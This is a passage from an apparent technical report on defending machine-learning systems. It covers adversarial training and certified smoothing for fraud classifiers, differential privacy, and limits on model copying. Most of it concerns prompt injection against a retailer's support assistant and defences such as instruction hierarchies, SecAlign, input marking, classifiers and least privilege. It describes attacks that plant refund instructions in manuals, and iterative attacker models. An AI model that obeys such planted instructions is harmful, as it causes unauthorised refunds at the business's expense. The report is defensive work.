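Step 3 is itself an attack, called projected gradient descent. It doesn't necessarily find the worst change, since a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model trained against this attack would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. The evidence supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, and an attacker may not use gradients.

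Developers have since extended the idea to language models by training them on examples of injected instructions.

### Gains and costs on images

Researchers have mostly tested adversarial training on photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every model and lowers a model's result if someone finds a stronger attack. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

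| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines a hardened and an ordinary network | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Best hardened network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Hardening a network greatly improves its accuracy under attack. An attacker with access to the ordinary network can make it misclassify every test picture, but the best hardened network still classifies almost three-quarters correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench is 75.22% accurate without an attack but only 42.66% under one.

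*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones to measure how much ordinary accuracy is lost, which papers on hardened models seldom report. Where Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture, the hardened models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under comparable limits on the attack. These averages include models from as early as 2018, and recent ones do better. The best hardened network in the table is 1.1 points behind the ordinary one, although it is larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. It is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any kind, which scores 99.5%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures may understate what developers could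 achieve now.

Losing a few points of accuracy can matter more to the payments company than the attack does. If it handles a million honest payments a month, wrongly blocking another 1% of them would mean 10,000 more blocked payments each month.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which produced the best hardened network, estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal step. It extrapolates from many training runs to predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computation developers used. People's accuracy on the attacked pictures also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the changes made a picture no longer match its label. Training a network to reach that level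 with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. A fraud classifier is far smaller, so if it normally trains in an hour, nine hours of training once a month is easily manageable.

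### Hardening a fraud classifier

Research on altered images is a poor guide to protecting payment models, because payment data limits what an attacker can change. An attacker can change any pixel in an image, but a fraudster can't change the age of the cardholder's account or make an amount negative. Simonetto and Ghamizi (2024), in *TabularBench*, noted that few researchers had studied defences for tabular data (records made up of separate fields). Models that use such data are also vulnerable. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that subtle changes fool card-fraud models, and that changes calculated using a model with gradients also fool models that have none.

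The most relevant test is *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which attacked models on four public datasets. Its main attack could move each field by 0.1 after scaling. On a set of loan records, with no other restrictions, the attack often produced impossible loans, such as one whose instalment didn't match its amount, interest rate and term. After the researchers discarded these, an average of 3.7 successful alterations remained, which makes the model look safe. But when they made the attack recalculate the instalment at every step and change only fields that a borrower controls, such as stated income, it produced 2,832 valid alterations that changed the model's prediction, from about 27,000 test loans.

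They measured performance by PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments. It suits rare events better than accuracy, because a model that approves every payment is 99% accurate when 1% are fraudulent. A model that ranks payments at random has a PR-AUC of about the share of frauds. The table gives results for a small neural network, averaged over three training runs.

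| Dataset | Share of frauds or defaults | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Hardened model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults (LCLD) | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Card payments with anonymised fields (CCFD) | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 |

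Adversarial training clearly worked on the loans. Under attack, the ordinary model ranked them much worse than chance, while the hardened model did about as well as the ordinary one did without an attack. This also suggests that hardening did little or no harm to performance on unaltered loans. The evidence on payments is weaker. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are smaller, and although they exceed the typical variation between runs, each average comes from only three runs. Adversarial training brought no gain on the anonymised card payments, where the researchers couldn't tell which changes were realistic.

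Zeng and colleagues also tried putting a filter in front of the model that cut off any value more than three standard deviations from the average. It didn't help on the loan data and lowered PR-AUC on all three payment datasets, including from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. Changes of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely push a value past such a cutoff, and the filter probably also discards information about payments that really are extreme. This supports building resistance into the model instead, though the comparison covers only one simple filter.

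The payments company might not be able to copy the method directly. Many companies detect fraud with boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of yes-or-no rules and lack the gradient that the training loop needs. Zeng and colleagues attacked these models but applied adversarial training only to the neural network.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, for changes up to a certain size. The model classifies many copies of the same payment, each with random noise added, and the majority result is used. The partition-and-vote method against poisoning also uses a majority vote, but among models trained on separate data.

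To score a payment, the company would make thousands of copies and add random noise to every field, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It would run the classifier on each copy and use the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than a certain radius can alter that answer. If the classifier gives the top answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the radius is

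R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "fraud" on 90% of the copies and "legitimate" on 10%. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because altering the payment moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and any classifier, however it works, must give the same answers where they overlap. In the worst case, a move of length r reduces the vote for "fraud" from 90% to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). A move of 0.3 would leave the vote at 75% or more, and it would take a move of at least 0.64 to bring it down to 50%.

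In practice the company can only estimate the 90% from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per input and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With those settings, the company would have to treat an observed 90% as about 89%, which reduces the radius to 0.61. Running a model thousands of times for each decision is slow, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness. A small fraud model may be fast enough, but the company would also have to retrain it on noisy inputs. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that a classifier that has never seen such inputs does badly on them. Developers can instead put a noise-removing model in front of the classifier, but that model's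 errors also make the classifier less accurate.

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the standard deviation of payment amounts is $80, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to $51 in the amount if no other field changes. It also covers a change of 0.45 standard deviations in each of two fields, or 0.064 in each of 100 fields.

A fraudster has no reason to stay within that distance. If he buys a $450 phone instead of the $900 one, he changes the amount by 5.6 standard deviations. He can also easily choose a different kind of shop. Models usually store such a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so switching category changes two entries by 1 each and moves the input a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, more than twice the radius.

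*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) presents a certificate that counts changed categories separately from numerical distance. On census records, it certified over 30% of predictions as correct at a distance of 1.9 when the attacker could change only numbers, but none beyond 0.75 when the attacker could also change two categories. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that certified methods often scale poorly to financial records with many fields of different types, which limits their use in practice.

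Certificates are modest even for images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length less than 0.5, equivalent to shifting one colour value in one pixel by about half its range. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and reducing accuracy on legitimate inputs. RobustBench lists a network with a different kind of proof, covering the same 8/255 changes as the rest of its main table. It has 32.24% provable accuracy and only 44.73% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The company would give up a lot of ordinary performance for a proof of that kind.

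### Differential privacy

A model can also leak its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out from the model's output whether that record was in the training set. Models often fit the examples they were trained on slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the record was in the set. An attacker who knew the details of a person's payment could learn that the person was a customer of this company. The harm is greater if a model was trained only on patients with a particular disease, because membership would reveal the diagnosis.

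Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and O any set of possible results. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

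A smaller privacy parameter ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73% (2.72 / 3.72). With ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%, so the guarantee allows the attacker to become almost certain.

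Companies usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training loop. For each payment in a batch, the software calculates how that payment would adjust the weights and shrinks the adjustment if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds up the adjustments, adds random noise and updates the weights. The limit keeps any single payment from having much influence, and the noise hides the rest. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a customer with 40 payments in the data gets much weaker protection unless the company treats all the customer's payments as a single record.

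*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) restates the guarantee as a limit on an attack's hit rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If an attacker wrongly identifies 1% of the records outside the training set as members, then at ε = 1 the attacker can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the records in it. Auditors can also use this limit to detect faulty software. If an attack correctly identifies 10% of members with a false-positive rate of 1%, then ε must be at least about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and a supplier that claims ε = 1 is wrong.

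Measured attacks often do much worse than the differential privacy guarantee allows. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports four membership attacks on models trained with ε between 0.1 and 8. Even at ε = 8, their chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member was close to 50%, the same as guessing. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) reports an attack on a store of text records rather than a classifier. The attacker was right 70.22% of the time without differential privacy, and accuracy fell towards 50% as ε decreased.

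A failed attack is only weak evidence of privacy, however. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2025) found that different attacks can produce considerably different results, so a record that is safe from one may be exposed to another. Privacy also depends on what else the company publishes. Some lenders tell rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, for example that a loan of $8,000 would have been approved. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that such explanations made membership attacks much more successful even with differential privacy, in several cases nearly doubling their accuracy or recall at moderate values of ε.

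The noise makes the model less accurate, particularly where data are scarce. Suppose the company publishes the number of disputed payments at each shop. One record changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise added by the standard method typically shifts the count by about 1. This hardly matters for a shop with 4,000 disputes, but it could make a shop with two disputes look like one with none. A classifier learns thousands of numbers from the same records and has to share the privacy allowance among them. Because fraud is rare, noise most easily obscures the examples the company most needs to learn from.

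Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) considers publishing the averages of d measurements on n people, where d is larger than n. If the errors are well below √d/n, an attack can very probably identify at least one participant, with a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 2n. With 10,000 genetic measurements on 1,000 people, that limit is 0.1. Averages much more accurate than that would very probably expose at least one participant, whatever method produced them. This result doesn't apply to the payments company, which has millions of payments and only a few hundred fields.

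### Query limits and model copying

Differential privacy protects the training records but doesn't stop anyone from querying the model to build a replica. The usual countermeasure is to limit how many queries each user can make in a given period. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists this among the defences that monitor for abnormal behaviour.

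Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 queries to build a good replica and the company allows each account 1,000 a day. With one account, the attacker would need 100 days, by which time the company would have retrained its model three times and part of the replica would be out of date. With 100 accounts, the attacker could finish in a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the checks on who can open an account. The limit also restricts black-box evasion, but less effectively, because evasion usually takes far fewer queries.

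Attackers also learn more from a model that gives more detailed answers. A fraudster using the payments system learns only whether a payment went through, and he has to use a real card for each attempt. If the company also sold fraud scores to other businesses through an API, a dishonest buyer could collect precise scores for invented payments at a small fee each. Rounding the scores would make the model harder to copy, but it would also make the scores less useful to honest buyers.

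The evidence on query limits is mostly expert judgement. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes schemes that make the user's computer solve a puzzle before each query, or that watch for accounts whose queries cover an unusually wide range of inputs. It concludes that access controls are practical but must carefully balance security and convenience. For language models, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) rates the effectiveness of query monitoring from low to high, depending on the kind of copying. A better test would train new replicas at several query limits and compare them with the original, as *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) does for four methods of copying language models. A fraud classifier has a much simpler output, so a query limit that protects a language model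 may not protect the classifier.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

The main objection to hardening the model is that its guarantees cover only a specified kind of change, whereas real attackers use any change that works. For example, the criminals who got past the commercial phishing detector cropped and blurred images. A fraudster can split one purchase into nine, move to another shop or trick the cardholder into approving the payment. If the standard deviation of purchase amounts is $80, the attack in *FraudBench* could change a typical amount by only $8. A model could pass that test and still miss most of the changes a fraudster would try.

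Defenders of hardening reply that even a bounded guarantee makes the attack less profitable. Suppose that lightly disguised $900 purchases get past the ordinary classifier 80% of the time, bringing in an average of $720 per attempt. The hardened classifier cuts the success rate to 20% and the average to $180. The fraudster does better to cut the purchase to $300, which restores the 80% success rate and brings in $240. Each success then costs the company $300 instead of $900, so its exposure falls by two-thirds unless he makes more attempts, and he would need three times as many stolen cards to take as much as before.

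Laboratory results support part of this reply. On CIFAR-10, the attacks changed all of the ordinary network's correct answers, but only about 21% of the best hardened network's. An attacker choosing pictures blindly would need about five attempts instead of one. An attacker with a copy of the model could find the vulnerable pictures in private and succeed at the first attempt, so the extra effort depends partly on keeping the model secret. None of these tests measures cost in money. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit as a stress test, not a full model of an attacker's costs, and propose that later tests base limits on money and profit.

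Their results on online payments suggest a way to make attacks harder without adversarial training. When the attack could alter any field as long as the record remained valid, it produced an average of 93.7 successful alterations. When it could alter only the fields that a fraudster plausibly controls, the average fell to 4.3, because most of what the model relied on was out of the fraudster's reach. The loan model relied heavily on what borrowers wrote about themselves, and the same restriction gave no protection. The payments company could therefore start by checking which fields its classifier depends on. It could then give more weight to fields that are slow or expensive to fake, such as the age of an account, though honest new customers would find it harder to get their payments approved.

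## The case for training language models and filters to refuse hostile instructions

The payments classifier receives every purchase as a row of numbers, and nothing a fraudster enters in those fields can give it a new task. The retailer's support assistant lacks this protection because it receives its instructions and its data in a single stream of text. If a customer asks whether she can return a blender, and the manufacturer's manual contains a line telling the assistant to issue a refund, the model puts that line through the same calculation as the retailer's own refund rule.

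Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands separately from user input, but language models have no such separation. The software that runs a model puts special markers between the parts of the input, and well-written software stops outsiders from inserting genuine markers. But a marker is another token, so it changes how the model treats the text that follows only if the model has been trained to respond to it. Attackers can also write text that imitates a marker. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

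An AI assistant can't ignore all instructions from outsiders, because some are legitimate, such as a customer's request for an answer in Spanish. Developers therefore try to train models to recognise which instructions to follow, or add filters to catch hostile ones.

The best argument for these defences is that the retailer doesn't have to redesign its application. It can switch to a better-trained model or put a filter around the existing one, and the success rate of common attacks falls at once. The assistant keeps all its abilities, whereas restricting its tools would remove some of them. The developer's training of the model also protects every company that uses it, including companies with no security staff.

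### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. The company's own system message ranks highest, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's message and tool output, which is anything that other software returns to the model. For the assistant, the retailer is the developer, the customer is the user and the manual is tool output.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Working down from the top level,

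Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply remains, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the retailer allows refunds only within 30 days. A customer's request for an answer in Spanish narrows the permitted replies to those in Spanish. If she demands a refund on a 90-day-old order, no permitted reply would satisfy her, so the model disregards the demand.

However, the formula doesn't stop the model from following a planted instruction that complies with the retailer's rules. If the manual contains an instruction to refund an order that is ten days old, for example, the model could follow it because the refund breaks none of those rules. Wallace and colleagues addressed this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction in tool output. The retailer could also state that manuals are only for information.

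Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two main kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across different priority levels and trained the model to fulfil the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained a second language model to write injections, which they put into web search results. The trained model needs no extra step when it is in use.

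The model trained on hierarchy examples resisted attacks better on every main test than a model with similar training but no such examples. The improvement was up to 63%, and up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without training the model to follow it worked much less well. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests, one of which used requests written to look like jailbreaks.

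Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each task has a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the reply obeys it.

1. An attacking model reads the rule and writes a message meant to make the other model break it.
2. It tries the message on the current version of that model, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
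3. The model in training answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and the software adjusts the weights.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, as in adversarial training for image classifiers. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. The table shows the effect on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Test | Before | After |
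|---|---|---|
| Resisting injections, OpenAI's internal set | 44% | 100% |
| Resisting injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Handling harmless requests, from the training tasks | 79% | 100% |
| Handling harmless requests, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score comes from OpenAI's own attack set, and the gain on the public CyberSecEval 2 is only three points. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents the lower half of these results under the heading "No capability regressions", although the chat score fell by five points. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless-looking tasks, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

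Other researchers are extending the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a fifth level to the hierarchy and penalises violations at the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses small text-processing programs to generate good and bad sample answers, so neither people nor another model needs to write them.

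### The AgentDojo benchmark

A test for a support assistant should measure what the assistant does as well as what it writes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built for this purpose. An agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency or a bank. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker plants text in a document telling the agent to send them money.

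The first version had 97 user tasks. The researchers paired each one with every attacker's task in the same setting, which gave

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security tests

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the outcome, for instance whether money left the account. Many other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which an injection might also fool.

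The attack success rate means little without the other two measures. In the 2024 tests, under 1% of the attacks on Command R+ succeeded, but the model completed only 25% of the user tasks, so it was probably also too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks, and about half the attacks on it succeeded.

The results also depend on how the attacker words the injection. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 4% of the time with the least effective of four standard wordings and 58% of the time with the most effective. A low rate on AgentDojo therefore reflects the wording as much as the model. Still, the full set of security tests cost about $35 to run on GPT-4o, so a developer could afford to repeat it after every change.

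### Preference training on injected examples

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow an instruction inserted into the data. For example, the researchers take the instruction "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" with the data "Omelette", and add "What are the origins of yoga?" to the data. The preferred answer is the recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. No one has to label the answers by hand, because the researchers know which instruction they inserted.

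For an input x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the recipe 10 times as likely and the answer about yoga one-hundredth as likely. The expression in square brackets is then log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

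When the model is in use, the application puts outside text, such as the retailer's manuals, in a separate part of the input, after a dedicated marker. *SecAlign* reported that the strongest injection it tested succeeded only 8% of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with no loss of usefulness.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the original method, applied it to a larger Llama model in *Meta-SecAlign* and found that it badly damaged the model's work as an agent. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the input, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. Chen and colleagues changed the training by putting about half of the injections before the data and using the model's own earlier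 answers as the training examples instead of answers from an outdated model.

The table compares the results with those of two commercial models that have their own undisclosed defences.

| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | With SecAlign | With Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
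| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SEP, attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

SecAlign's perfect score on AgentDojo is worth little because the agent completed only 6% of its tasks. Meta-SecAlign stopped most of the previously successful attacks without this drop in completed tasks. It also greatly increased the number of tasks completed, but only for this Llama model, which had often repeated tool calls or made none. The researchers can't explain why the training fixed this. Three other models completed one or two percentage points fewer tasks after the training.

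The commercial models did well on both agent benchmarks but badly on SEP, which tests whether a model follows stray instructions in ordinary text tasks. Their developers may have trained them mainly against harmful actions, though Chen and colleagues could not check this. The retailer would care more about the agent results, since it loses money on a refund but usually not on an irrelevant sentence.

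In a test by Chen and colleagues, such training made a model better at handling text that merely contains commands, as many customers' emails do. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time and the undefended one 19.8%.

The method adds no computation when the model is in use, but it assumes that the user is honest and that the application can identify untrusted text. It would protect the retailer from a dishonest supplier's manual but not from a customer who types a hostile instruction, which is one reason to combine it with a ranking that gives the retailer's instructions priority over the customer's.

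### Marking untrusted text

It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and alter the text it receives. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this: putting delimiters around outside text, inserting a mark throughout it, or encoding it in another form. The instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey any marked text. All three methods reduce the attack success rate.

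*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a defence that inserted a special token after every eight characters of an incoming email's sender, subject and body. This made successful attacks less likely and mostly preserved the quality of Gemini's email summaries. But the researchers concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the injection, which made the model less likely to recognise them as commands. They expected it to fail against attacks in some languages. The extra tokens also lengthen the text the model processes.

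Under attack on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 56% of user tasks with delimiters and 50% without them, a small difference given the margin of error. Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better. It cut the attack success rate from about half to 28% and, when there was no attack, raised the share of tasks completed from 69% to 86%, probably because it kept the agent's attention on the original request.

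### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can screen text before the model reads it or before the user sees the reply. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a small language model that the company ProtectAI had trained to recognise injections. It checked the result of every tool call and stopped the agent if it found an injection. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but GPT-4o then completed only 21% of user tasks under attack. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because stopping the agent also abandons the user's task. The detector also raised many false alarms.

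False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives 500,000 honest messages a year and 900 injections, of which eight would succeed. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages would block 5,000 of them to prevent at most eight successful injections. If it wrongly flagged 0.05%, it would block 250 honest messages.

Anthropic has come closest to the lower figure, though for a different problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and other weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. A language model wrote questions and answers about both kinds, and other software translated them, rephrased them and added known jailbreak techniques. They then trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the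 user's input, and the other scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check of the whole reply.

The model refused 14% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with the filters, which had not been trained on those attempts. The filters increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

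Anthropic has since replaced this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first check is a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers that the language model has already computed for each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. This can take about 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate model. If the score is high, a larger classifier examines the reply together with the question, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 5.5% of exchanges needed the second check.

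The new system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, which the researchers compare with the earlier figure of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design may have brought a much smaller improvement than that comparison suggests. The saving is clearer in computation, where the new system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one. The best probe, used alone, let through about 1.4% of a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts.

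These classifiers would not protect the retailer from a false refund, because a request to refund a blender contains nothing on the forbidden list. The retailer would need a classifier trained on injections, and nobody has shown that one can match these error rates. Harmful chemistry can be recognised from its content, but the words "refund this order" could be a legitimate instruction from a manager or an attack planted in a manual.

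### What the retailer would gain

Eight successful injections a year at $5,000 each cost the retailer $40,000. If a better-trained model cut the success rate in the same proportion as Meta-SecAlign did on AgentDojo, from 14.7% to 1.9%, the loss would fall to about $5,200. The retailer would have to test the new model and perhaps put manuals in a separate part of the input, but it wouldn't have to rebuild the assistant. The estimate assumes that real attackers use injections like those in the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to stronger attacks tailored to it.

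Adding more filters doesn't necessarily reduce the loss further. Guo and colleagues tried several additions, including a second model that judged whether each reply respected the hierarchy. Most helped the original GPT-5-Mini on fixed tests. With the hierarchy-trained version, they added little resistance and caused a larger loss of general ability, and some reduced both. A monitor that judges complete replies also makes customers wait for a second model, so the retailer might use it only when the assistant is about to issue a refund.

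## The case for limiting what an AI system can do

Even a well-trained language model sometimes follows a planted instruction, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. Organisations can therefore assume that someone will occasionally fool the model, and design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do much damage. Training and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, and this design reduces the loss from those that still occur.

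The best argument for this approach is that ordinary software can enforce the limits. If the retailer's payment software rejects every refund above $100, an attacker can't get a $5,000 refund by manipulating the model, because the payment software doesn't interpret the customer's message. The retailer doesn't have to recognise the attack or predict its wording, and the limit works equally well when the model makes a mistake without being attacked.

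### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warned security staff that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. Keeping commands and user input apart prevents SQL injection, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training models to rank instructions, marking outside text and detecting attacks are all attempts to add one. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be prevented completely. This argument is not a proof, and it depends on how current models work, so a different kind of model could change the answer.

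He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, an attacker gets a program to do something that the program has permission to do but the attacker doesn't. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fix a language model in the same way. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model can use. If an organisation couldn't tolerate the worst result, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

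SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears the same will happen with AI. *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a Help Net Security article on a 2026 report by the network company Cisco, gives some support for this. Most organisations planned to use agents in their business, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them.

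### Ways to limit a system

Least privilege means giving a user or system only the access its task requires. The support assistant needs to look up a customer's orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices or read other customers' records. David C recommends a stricter version, which came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a supplier's manual, the assistant could do only what the supplier could do, so it couldn't issue refunds.

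Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. It is most useful for agents that write and run code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for an agent that analyses a company's database, since an injection could otherwise make the agent damage live systems or send data to an outside server. But a sandbox does not prevent misuse of the connections it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still email confidential data to an attacker.

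Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the software carries it out. An organisation can also use information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and uses that record to limit which actions the data may influence.

### A $5,000 refund request

Suppose a customer who has bought only a $60 blender sends a message that fools the assistant into requesting a $5,000 refund. The table shows the most the retailer could lose to this customer in a month under different limits.

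| Limit in the payment software | What happens to the request | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The software pays it | $5,000, and more if he asks again |
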